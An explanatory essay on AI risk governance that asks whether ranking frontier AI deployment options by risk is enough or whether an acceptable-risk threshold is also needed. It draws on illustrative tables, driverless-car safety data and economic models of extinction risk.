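# Ranking AI deployment options by risk reduction, and whether a threshold of acceptable risk is also needed

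## The question and the terms it uses

A company that has trained an AI model must decide whether and how to deploy it. It can offer the model to anyone, or release it with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and staff who monitor for misuse. It can also sell access only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, or shelve the model. These options differ in how much good they do and how much harm they could allow. The harm may be very large with frontier AI, the usual name for the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which could help someone make a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack on a power grid.

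The company, or a regulator overseeing it, can compare the available options and choose the one that lowers risk most, perhaps after allowing for benefits. Alternatively, it can set a level of risk that counts as safe enough and reject every option that exceeds it. Much of the appeal of only comparing is that nobody has to name the chance of catastrophe they would tolerate, which is a hard number to defend. It is not clear whether they can do without that number, and the answer depends on what the comparison is for.

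### Risk and the options

Risk here means the probability of a stated harm over a stated period, together with how severe the harm is. The period is easy to forget, but without it a figure such as "a 1% risk" doesn't specify how big the risk is. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years, it has about a 9.6% chance of happening at least once in a decade. At 0.2% a year, the chance over a decade is about 2%.

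This sense of "risk" comes from safety engineering and is narrower than the one used in general management. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares the two. ISO 31000, the international standard for managing risk in organisations of any kind, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, limits it to the probability and severity of harm. The narrower sense suits the present question better because it keeps a model's benefits out of the risk figure, so anyone who wants to weigh benefits against risks can do so openly.

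The option set is the list of courses of action that the decider compares. Ziosi and colleagues give deployment, delay, restriction and additional mitigation (further safeguards) as typical entries for a frontier developer. The list may or may not include the option of not deploying at all. Whoever draws it up settles part of the outcome, because a comparison among three kinds of release can only recommend a release.

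The remaining terms are easier to define with an example, in which all the numbers are invented. Suppose a developer has four options, and someone has calculated the yearly probability of one specified catastrophe happening anywhere in the world under each option, along with each option's yearly benefits in money.

| Option | Yearly probability of the catastrophe | Marginal risk relative to no deployment | Yearly benefits |
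|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | 1.0% | 0.80 percentage points | $10bn |
| Guarded release | 0.40% | 0.20 percentage points | $8bn |
| Release to vetted customers | 0.25% | 0.05 percentage points | $3bn |
| No deployment | 0.20% | 0 | $0 |

The bottom row lists a 0.20% risk even though the model isn't deployed, because the probability covers the whole world. That 0.20% comes from other developers' models and remains whatever this developer does.

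The example simplifies real decisions in several ways. Every row involves the same catastrophe, with the same severity, so the options differ only in how probable they make it. Real options can also differ in the kind of harm. "No deployment" has to mean that the developer's own staff do not use the model either. That is a strong assumption because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and such use can carry significant risks that few outsiders examine.

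The table also assumes that shelving the model is the safest option. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disputes this for some circumstances. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, the company argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers could set the pace and the world could become less safe. If that were true here, the bottom row would show a figure higher than 0.20%, and shelving the model might not be the least risky option.

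### Levels, differences and limits

Absolute risk is the total risk under an option, without comparison to other options. The second column of the table gives it as a yearly probability, which is 1.0% for unrestricted release and 0.25% for release to vetted customers. Engineers also use the term residual risk for the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If guarded release is unrestricted release with filters and monitoring added, those safeguards cut the yearly probability from 1.0% to a residual risk of 0.40%.

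*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a baseline, which is the situation against which one measures the change. The table uses "no deployment" as the baseline, so each marginal figure is the absolute figure minus 0.20. Other baselines the paper lists are human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. Each would give different marginal figures for the same release, so a marginal figure is hard to interpret unless its baseline is stated.

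A comparative ranking orders the options by how much risk each carries, but it does not mark a point at which they stop being tolerable. The invented developer's options, from least to most risky, are no deployment, vetted customers, guarded release and unrestricted release. The order is the same in the absolute and marginal columns because each marginal figure is the absolute figure minus 0.20.

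A risk threshold does mark such a point. It is a level of risk above which an option is ruled out, and it can be absolute or marginal. Suppose the developer adopts an absolute threshold of 0.30% a year. This rules out unrestricted and guarded release and leaves the other two options. A marginal threshold of 0.10 percentage points has the same effect here, but the two kinds of threshold can give different results in other cases.

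Absolute and marginal thresholds can give different results. Suppose other developers become more reckless, so that the risk from them rises from 0.20% to 0.35%, while this developer's own contribution stays the same. Releasing to vetted customers now has an absolute risk of 0.40%, but its marginal risk is still 0.05 percentage points. The release therefore still meets the marginal threshold but exceeds the absolute threshold of 0.30%. Not releasing the model would also exceed the absolute threshold, because the risk from other developers is already 0.35%. An absolute threshold on worldwide risk can thus be impossible for any single company to meet. This is a problem if the threshold is meant to guide the company's decisions, but such a threshold may suit a government that wants to know whether the industry as a whole has become too dangerous.

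A threshold is one kind of acceptance criterion, which is any rule, numerical or verbal, for deciding whether the remaining risk may be taken. The best-known verbal criterion is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", the duty to keep reducing risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The University of York's *Risk acceptance*, which gives guidance on regulating robotic and autonomous systems, makes the approving bodies responsible for accepting the remaining risk. It adds that some regimes give these bodies very clear criteria, such as ALARP, while others may require a more ad hoc justification. So a person can doubt that AI needs a numerical threshold and still hold that it needs some acceptance criterion.

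### Three questions in one decision

People who argue over whether comparing risks is enough to guide deployment are often addressing different questions: which option is least risky, whether any of the options is permissible for the developer, and what rule other people can hold the developer to.

Given the risk estimates, a ranking identifies the least risky option without any threshold. It does this for every list, however risky the options are. If "no deployment" is removed from the table, release to vetted customers ranks first, and it would still rank first if every figure in the table were fifty times higher.

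Risk managers treat the question of which options are acceptable separately from which option is best, because several options may be acceptable, or none. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable from those for deciding between options, and say that an organisation should set both before it assesses anything. In the process they describe, the developer must also find the risk acceptable before it decides about release. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and assesses it again, repeating these steps until the risk is acceptable.

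Established safety practice follows that order, but it is not obviously the only sensible one. An economist might reply that whether a level of risk is acceptable depends entirely on the benefits it brings, so the developer should pick the option with the best balance of the two. The developer would still need a criterion for going ahead, but it would be a weighing of risks and benefits rather than a fixed limit. Whether such a weighing can replace a threshold is one of the main points in dispute.

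The two questions are most easily confused in discussions of marginal risk. Suppose the invented developer announces, "Selling to vetted customers adds only 0.05 percentage points." The figure is a comparison between two rows of the table, but the word "only" makes it sound like a reason to go ahead. An extra 0.05 points is one additional chance in two thousand, every year, of a worldwide catastrophe. To conclude that the sales are acceptable, the developer must also assume, even if it doesn't say so, either that one in two thousand is small enough, which is a threshold, or that $3bn a year is worth the added risk, which is a weighing of benefits.

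The question of what rule others can hold the developer to involves people who do not make the decision: regulators, customers, competitors and the public, who bear most of the risk. A developer with excellent judgment and honest estimates that always chose well case by case might not need a threshold. But outsiders could not tell its decisions from those of a careless rival that also claimed to weigh each case. They need a commitment made in advance that someone other than the developer can check against the facts.

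Critics of current practice mostly have this in mind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the documents in which twelve frontier developers set out how they manage severe risks, concludes that the commitments are too vague for a reader to predict what a company will decide, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that the company make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, and notify the authorities when its models cross them. Someone who agreed with every release decision these companies have made could still think both criticisms fair.

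A threshold might therefore be needed for one of these purposes and not for another. A developer could make good decisions without a fixed limit and still owe the public one, much as a driver who judges speed well must still obey the speed limit. Conversely, a company might need a private limit to keep its staff from talking themselves into a risky launch, while a regulator prefers to enforce something easier to observe, such as a list of safeguards. A limit simple enough for an outsider to verify may also be a poor guide to decisions, since it will sometimes forbid a release that was worth making or allow one that was not.

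### Why the matter is live

Both ways of judging are already in use, sometimes in the same document. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed the frameworks that frontier developers have adopted. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says that such frameworks are especially valuable where a model creates "heightened marginal risk", which is a comparison, and that developers define thresholds to keep risks within acceptable levels, which is a limit.

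Developers increasingly assess risk by comparison. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that evaluations of marginal risk inform major developers' development and deployment decisions, but that these developers are inconsistent about which baseline they mean. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six companies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to their competitors' models. Anthropic has since explained that its earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, and that it no longer makes that commitment unilaterally. It does promise to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company's marginal contribution is small.

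Official codes, by contrast, call for a threshold of acceptable risk. The European Commission describes the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to specifying acceptance criteria for the gravest risks and to deciding on that basis whether to proceed, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. They must also describe and justify those criteria in a written framework and, under the fuller text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, confirm the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Showing only that a model is less risky than the alternatives does not meet these commitments.

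## What a ranking by risk alone can and cannot decide

A developer could try to manage without the kind of acceptance criteria that signatories to the European code must write. It would estimate the risk of each option and choose the one with the lowest. On the invented figures, that option is shelving the model.

If shelving a model is an option, it is nearly always the safest one, so a developer that ranks options by risk alone will shelve nearly everything it makes, even a model that adds only a one-in-a-billion risk. No company works this way, and people who rank options by risk either leave shelving off the list or consider benefits at some point.

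### When the order is enough

A ranking by risk is sometimes enough to settle a decision, most clearly when the decider has to take one of the ranked options. Suppose a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and then learns that the model can help people make a pathogen. Anyone can copy and run the weights, so the developer can't recall them. It can alert governments, release tools that help defenders, or keep quiet. Costs aside, it should choose whichever option leaves the least risk, even if every option is frightening. A threshold of acceptable risk wouldn't help it choose. If every option exceeds the threshold, the developer learns that its situation is dire, which governments may badly want to know, but it still has to choose one.

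The ranking by risk is also enough to choose between two options when one is safer and at least as beneficial. Decision theorists say that the safer option dominates the other. If new filters lower the yearly probability of catastrophe under guarded release from 0.40% to 0.35%, and the release still yields $8bn a year, the developer should use the new filters. It can decide this without putting a dollar value on a given chance of catastrophe.

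Dominance is rarer than it sounds. None of the four options in the example dominates another, because each step down in risk also costs money. Real safeguards often involve a similar tradeoff. A filter strict enough to stop a bioterrorist will probably also block some honest biologists. Even when one option does dominate another, that only eliminates the worse option. The developer now knows never to release the model with the old filters, but it still has to decide whether to release it with the new ones.

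### The same order at any level of risk

Suppose all four estimates are too low by a factor of 20. The table shows the original and corrected estimates, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years if the years are independent.

| Option | Rank, safest first | Yearly probability | Over ten years | Yearly probability, times 20 | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 1 | 0.20% | 2.0% | 4% | 34% |
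| Release to vetted customers | 2 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 5% | 40% |
| Guarded release | 3 | 0.40% | 3.9% | 8% | 57% |
| Unrestricted release | 4 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 20% | 89% |

Both sets of figures give the same ranking, because multiplying every figure by the same positive number doesn't change their order. So if shelving the system isn't among the options ranked, a developer that picks the lowest-risk option will sell to vetted customers whether the chance of catastrophe within a decade is 2.5% or 40%.

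A developer that estimated the risk at 40% would probably stop, but the ranking procedure has no rule requiring this. If the developer stops at 40% but not at 2.5%, it is applying an acceptance criterion that it never wrote down.

The differences in risk between options give more information than their order alone, because they grow with the scale of the risks. Compared with no deployment, release to vetted customers adds 0.05 percentage points of risk a year on the original figures and 1 percentage point on the larger ones. Someone comparing marginal risks would therefore notice the factor of 20. But they would miss a rise in the risk from other developers, because it leaves the marginal figures unchanged.

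### How the list decides the winner

Which option ranks first depends on which options are on the list. With all four listed, shelving the model ranks first. Without shelving, release to vetted customers does. If that is removed too, perhaps because the sales staff find vetting too slow, guarded release ranks first, and its 60% reduction in risk compared with unrestricted release looks impressive. But the risk of guarded release is 0.40% a year in all three lists, twice the 0.20% a year from shelving the model.

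Shortening the list never reverses the order of the options that stay on it, so each pairwise comparison remains sound. But it can change which option has the lowest risk and how good that option looks. Adding a worse option can also make the others look better. If the developer adds a fifth option, publishing the weights with no safeguards at all, and puts its risk at 3% a year, then even unrestricted release cuts the risk by two thirds by comparison.

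A percentage reduction alone doesn't show how much risk remains. A 60% cut lowers the 1.0% yearly risk from unrestricted release to 0.40%. The same percentage cut would lower a 20% risk to 8%, which is still eight times the 1.0% risk from unrestricted release. The percentage also depends on whose risk is counted. If the developer leaves out the 0.20 percentage points that come from other companies, the safeguards that cut total risk from 1.0% to 0.40% cut its own contribution from 0.80 to 0.20 percentage points, and it can advertise a 75% reduction.

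Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies decision-making, and his colleagues reached a similar view in a 1980 report for the NRC, the United States' nuclear regulator. They concluded that how people define the problem, including which options and consequences they consider, controls many decisions about acceptable risk. They also called the choice of decision method political, since each method tends to favour particular interests.

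Requiring every list to include "no deployment" would stop the trick, and a regulator might well want that rule. But anyone who then decides by risk alone would again shelve every model for which shelving is the safest option.

### Sen and Fischhoff on choosing without an absolute standard

However, there is a respectable tradition of thinking that practical decisions need comparison. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen defended this view for justice in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), where he attacked the habit of beginning with a description of the perfectly just society. In a passage that the French review site La Vie des idées quotes, he denied that comparing two alternatives requires "a prior identification of a supreme alternative". According to openDemocracy, his examples are that a person can find out whether Kilimanjaro or Mount McKinley is higher without knowing that Everest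 is higher than both, and can rank a Picasso against a Van Gogh without deciding whether the *Mona Lisa* is the best picture in the world.

According to the philosopher Laura Valentini, a critic of Sen, he claims that an account of perfect justice is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing real societies. It isn't sufficient because one society may fall short in liberty and another in equality, and a description of the ideal doesn't show which shortfall is worse.

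Applied to AI, Sen's argument implies that a company can judge guarded release safer than unrestricted release without describing a perfectly safe release. This is true and useful, because people who will never agree on how much risk is acceptable may still agree on better filters. But it doesn't show that a threshold of acceptable risk is unnecessary. Sen argues against the need for an ideal, or best possible case, and a threshold is more like a pass mark. A climber who knows only that Mount McKinley is higher than Kilimanjaro can't tell whether Kilimanjaro is high enough to require time to adjust to the thin air.

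Sen's critics doubt that he can do without the ideal even for justice. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) argues that reformers need an account of the just society they are heading for, because they have to do more than compare the next two steps. They have to weigh principles of justice against each other, and they may have to decide whether one generation should make a sacrifice so that later ones can live in a more just society. A similar problem arises in deployment. A developer could pick the safest release on its list ten times in a row, each adding 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk, and end up with an extra half a point that nobody would have agreed to at the outset.

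*On Sen on comparative justice* argues that Sen never delivers the comparative theory he promises, and that if there are as many different values as he believes, justice is only one of them. Risk is likewise only one consideration among several, so even a complete and correct ranking of options by risk would not establish which one the developer ought to choose.

Fischhoff's argument for comparing options is more relevant to deployment. In the book *Acceptable Risk* (1981), he and his colleagues argued that people accept options, not risks. His 1994 article, also titled *Acceptable Risk*, gives everyday examples. A driver takes on extra danger to pass a slow car and save time, but may also delay the trip home until well after the bars close. The risks people accept this way "need not be acceptable in any absolute sense", since a small change in the benefits or the alternatives would lead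 the same people to choose differently. He also cites a US Environmental Protection Agency survey of health risks to Americans, which found no fixed level that was acceptable in all cases.

Another of his examples is a limit on the risk to anyone living at the boundary of a chemical plant. The limit applies equally to a middle-aged worker who chose the spot for its cheap housing and short commute and to a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the plant was built. Their risk may be identical, but it is much easier to say that the worker has accepted it.

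This is a strong objection to using one number for every technology. It has less force against a limit that people set for one technology after considering its benefits, and Fischhoff doesn't conclude that comparison is enough. He proposes that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Even the safest option on a list can fail this test. Release to vetted customers brings in $3bn a year, but billions of the people it exposes to catastrophe will receive none of that money. Unless they gain in some other way, for instance from medicines that the customers develop, the release fails his test however small the added risk is, whereas any threshold above zero would allow some risk to them.

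### From "better" to "permissible"

We need a further premise to conclude that an option is permissible just because it is better than another. Choosing the least dangerous of three routes through a crowd does not justify driving through it, because the driver could have stopped.

A ranking by risk could help show that an option is acceptable if the worse option is already acceptable. For example, if society accepts human drivers and a driverless car is safer in every respect, the driverless car seems acceptable too. This argument is weak if "accepts" only means "tolerates". Fischhoff notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, uses "tolerable" for risks that people put up with until a better trade-off comes along. Someone who tolerates a risk only because there is no alternative hasn't agreed that it is a fair standard for later options.

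A more promising premise is that the list contains everything the decider could do, including doing nothing. At least one option on such a list must be permissible, unless there are tragic dilemmas, as some philosophers believe, in which a person does wrong whatever they choose. If any option is permissible, the best one is. I think this is the best argument that comparison alone is enough, since it shows that an option is permissible without using a threshold. But "best" here has to mean best all things considered, and the least risky option may not be the best in that sense. On this argument, a comparison could replace a threshold only if it covered every option and everything that matters about each, and a ranking by risk covers far less.

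### When not deploying is the riskier option

Driverless cars are a well-studied case in which holding a technology back may be more dangerous than releasing it. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Regulators could allow driverless cars to go on sale as soon as they were slightly safer than the average human driver, or wait until the cars were nearly perfect. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy institute, compare these policies by modeling future road deaths in 500 scenarios. The model's inputs include how fast buyers replace their old cars, how fast driverless cars improve, whether people drive more because of them, and whether ordinary cars also become safer.

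Two of the scenarios show how the result comes about. In one, driverless cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020 and become about 90% safer by 2035. Forty years after their launch, they account for 80% of the miles that Americans travel. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, rules keep driverless cars off the market until 2040, when they are almost perfect. Adoption then takes 30 years instead of 40, but the cars have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070. Most of the gap comes from the 20-year delay. The researchers also expect the cars to improve faster when more of them are on the road, because the software learns from the miles it drives, so a later launch also delays improvement.

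The full report, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, found that releasing cars at 10% safer saved more lives in the long term than waiting for 75% or 90%. This was true under every combination of conditions the researchers explored, and the short-term result was the same under nearly all of them. In the few exceptions, early release leads to more deaths at first but saves more lives later, so a ranking by deaths over a short period would differ from one over a long period. This is close to the sacrifice between generations that Crooked Timber raised against Sen.

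These results come from a model and depend on the cars being safer than human drivers from the first day. Kalra thought the right answer probably lay between the two policies, because a public backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. RAND discloses that her husband was running Nuro, an autonomous vehicle developer, and states that this did not influence the work.

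Kalra and Groves used their comparison to choose between thresholds. The policies they compared would allow cars to go on sale once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. A regulator who followed their advice would still have to reject a car that was only 5% safer, and would need a way to identify such a car. RAND said in 2017 that there was no accepted method for measuring whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

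Driverless cars have since reached the public mainly as taxis run by companies, and most of the usable evidence comes from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, or about three instead of 58. They had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The advantage in serious crashes has grown in successive analyses. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found an 85% reduction, and a later update from Waymo, at about 170 million miles, put it at 92%.

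The company has an interest in these numbers, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. Companies have to report minor crashes that ordinary drivers never report, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The advantage was much smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human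 rate, though the sample was small. The researchers could not make the same comparison for other companies, which don't have to disclose comparable mileage.

Raw crash counts look more alarming. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found that Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. But the fleet was growing, and more than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injuries. Waymo cars have also been in a few fatal crashes in which they did not appear to be at fault. Experts told the newspaper that the data still come from limited operating conditions.

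Waymo's record supports the idea that driverless cars can beat human drivers before they are flawless. It doesn't test the policy that RAND favoured, because Waymo's cars are far more than 10% safer on most of these measures, and on serious injuries they have passed even the strictest policy's 90% threshold. We also can't yet learn much from it about deaths, which Kalra and Groves counted. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so 37,000 deaths is a little over one per 100 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have had only about three over Waymo's whole distance. Waymo treats the crash comparison as a check after the fact. It judges whether its cars are ready for the road using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

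A frontier AI developer would face a similar choice if Anthropic is right that a careful company's withdrawal can make the world more dangerous. If the yearly risk of no deployment were 0.30% instead of 0.20%, with the other rows unchanged, release to vetted customers, at 0.25%, would be both safer and more beneficial than shelving the model. The ranking would settle that choice, but not the choice between vetted customers and the guarded release, which is riskier but more lucrative. The 0.30% would be much harder to establish than a crash rate, because people can count road accidents with and without driverless taxis, but this figure would rest on a guess about what rival developers will do. It would also hold only for a company that can't control its rivals. A government able to restrain every developer at once would have another option, which might carry less risk than any on the company's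 list.

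## Weighing benefits against risks in place of a threshold

To choose between a safer option and a more lucrative one, economists convert the risk into money. They multiply the probability that an option adds by the loss the catastrophe would cause, and subtract the result from the option's benefits:

net value = yearly benefits − (marginal risk × L)

L is the dollar loss from the catastrophe. The baseline for marginal risk is no deployment, so shelving the model has a net value of zero. The developer picks the option with the highest net value, which requires a figure for L but no threshold of acceptable risk.

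### Break-even losses

If L is $1,000bn, unrestricted release adds an expected loss of 0.80% of L, or $8bn a year, which leaves $2bn of its $10bn in benefits. Guarded release leaves $6bn and release to vetted customers leaves $2.5bn, so guarded release has the largest net benefit.

The option with the highest net value depends on L. The break-even loss for two options is the value of L at which their net values are equal. Moving from guarded to unrestricted release brings in another $2bn a year and adds 0.60 percentage points of risk. Their net values are equal when 0.006 × L = $2bn, which gives a break-even loss of about $333bn. The table lists the break-even loss for each step up in risk.

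| Step | Extra yearly benefits | Extra yearly risk | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| From no deployment to vetted customers | $3bn | 0.05 points | $6,000bn |
| From vetted customers to guarded release | $5bn | 0.15 points | $3,333bn |
| From guarded to unrestricted release | $2bn | 0.60 points | $333bn |

Unrestricted release is therefore best if the catastrophe would cost less than about $333bn, guarded release is best between $333bn and $3,333bn, and release to vetted customers is best between $3,333bn and $6,000bn. Above $6,000bn, the developer should shelve the model.

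Some real disasters would exceed all of these figures. American agencies that set safety policy value a life at around $10m, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, $6,000bn equals 600,000 deaths, less than half of the 1.3 million that Covid-19 caused in the United States.

Unlike a ranking, this method takes the level of risk into account. If all the risks are again 20 times higher and L stays at $1,000bn, release to vetted customers adds one percentage point of risk, so its expected loss is $10bn against benefits of $3bn. Its net value is −$7bn, compared with −$32bn for guarded release and −$150bn for unrestricted release. Shelving the model is then the best option, even though nobody has set a threshold.

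Like ranking, weighing benefits against risks works only if shelving is one of the options. Without it, release to vetted customers would rank first despite a net loss of $7bn a year. The developer also has to put things as different as new medicines, jobs and deaths on a common scale, and to put a price on the catastrophe, which may be as hard to defend as a tolerable probability.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

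A constant price per unit of risk makes sense only when the risk is small. Someone might accept $100,000 to bear a 1% risk of death, but few people would accept $10m to die for certain. For large risks, economists usually work with well-being instead of dollars.

Jones did this in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the main model of the working-paper version, Jones (2023), AI either kills everyone at once or raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10%. Everyone shares equally in the growth. A planner adds up the well-being of everyone alive, now and later, gives less weight to later years, and counts death as zero. The planner should use the AI if

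(1 − δ) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI,

where δ is the chance of extinction. The highest risk worth taking is therefore 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it.

That ratio depends on how much people gain from becoming richer. Jones represents this with γ, the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but when γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, based on American figures of about $250,000 and $40,000. With γ at 2, this puts the average American's well-being at 6, where the ceiling is 7.

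| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, and death rates halve | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking in each case. When γ is 2, even infinite wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk. Going from 6 to 7 on the scale would be worth a risk of one in seven if people otherwise stayed at 6. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, once later years are discounted, so the limit falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

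Longer lives make much larger risks worth taking. In the middle column, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The benefit of extra years isn't capped the way the benefit of extra consumption is. Jones can weigh those years directly against extinction because his planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would reject this equivalence, and that rejecting it could lower the tolerable risk. The figures above 25% therefore depend on a disputable assumption, since extinction would also end every project that people expect others to carry on after them.

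Jones also has a simpler version, in which society can run the AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use brings 10% growth and a fixed chance of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. If the risk is 1% a year, that limit is 10. The value of a year of life starts at 6 and rises as people get richer. With γ at 1, it reaches 10 only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and society has run a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, it reaches 10 after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the limit is 5, so society should never start using the AI because the value of a year of life is already 6.

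### Later versions

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much lower figures from a similar model. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, their planner would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction if the curvature is 1. At a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner would accept only 0.28% (misprinted in the text as 0.0028%), and at 2 about 0.001%.

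Most of the gap comes from how they value life today. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At a curvature of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones puts it at six. Using Jones's six in their formula, with nothing else changed, raises the tolerable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Jones's value is better supported because it comes from estimates of what people will give up to avoid small risks of death.

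*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers only people who are already alive. In its simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch, because medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, meaning x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%. The paper's later models allow for safety research, impatience and the diminishing value of extra years. In many of them, the best policy is to pause for months or a few years once the technology is ready, and then launch.

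Safety research also changes the original model. Houlden's summary and extension of Jones's paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), adds the option of pausing. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and the corrected results include cases in which some pause is best.

The answers in these papers range from 0.001% to 97%. The gap reflects choices about the curvature of utility (γ), the value of a year of life and whether future people count, and has little to do with how dangerous AI is. Someone who can't say whether a 5% or a 35% chance of extinction is tolerable probably can't say whether γ is 2 or 1 either. Economists estimate curvature from ordinary behaviour, but Growiec and Prettner warn that people's willingness to move consumption between years may be a poor guide to humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

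Weighing benefits against risks is more useful for deciding how much to spend on safety, the subject of Jones's 2025 paper. He assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, and that spending can remove at most half of that risk, with a full year's GDP removing a quarter. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if a life is worth only $5m. He also ran 10 million simulations with other assumptions, in which the best level averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved little, but at least 1% in about two thirds. People who disagree widely about the value of a life could therefore agree to spend more on safety, even if they could never agree on a threshold of acceptable risk.

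### Who gains and who is exposed

A company that counts only its own losses will set L too low. Suppose the invented developer is worth $300bn. Its shareholders can't lose more than that, so with L capped at $300bn, unrestricted release is the best option for them. Jones says that AI labs' actions have "huge externalities", meaning effects on people outside the decision, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

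The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson would object even if the company counted everyone's losses. In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), he criticises adding up gains and losses across people, because it lets a benefit to one person cancel a danger to another. He starts from a presumption that nobody may impose a risk on someone else. An absolute ban would make ordinary life impossible, since even driving to work endangers strangers. So he allows people to impose a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving can pass this test because drivers endanger one another but all benefit from being free to drive.

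Guarded release does well in the cost-benefit calculation when L is $1,000bn, with benefits of $8bn and an expected loss of $2bn. The developer could pay out that $2bn as compensation, about 25 cents a year for each person on Earth, and still be $6bn ahead. Cost-benefit analysis generally requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, whereas Hansson's test, like Fischhoff's, requires that the people exposed actually benefit. They may never receive the compensation.

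One reply is that holding AI back also harms people who have no say in the decision. Jones expects poor people to be more willing to gamble on AI, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch, other things equal, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. This is a serious point, but it supports release only if the gains reach those people, which Jones's model assumes.

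Another reply is that requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, so no large project would go ahead. Hansson accepts this, so he asks for a fair system instead of individual consent. But people can reasonably want some say without wanting a veto. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was 58 when he wrote in *Full speed ahead* that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has more influence than almost anyone on whether Häggström will live to 65. He attributes the case for accelerating AI to both Amodei and Bostrom, and calls it abhorrent in present circumstances.

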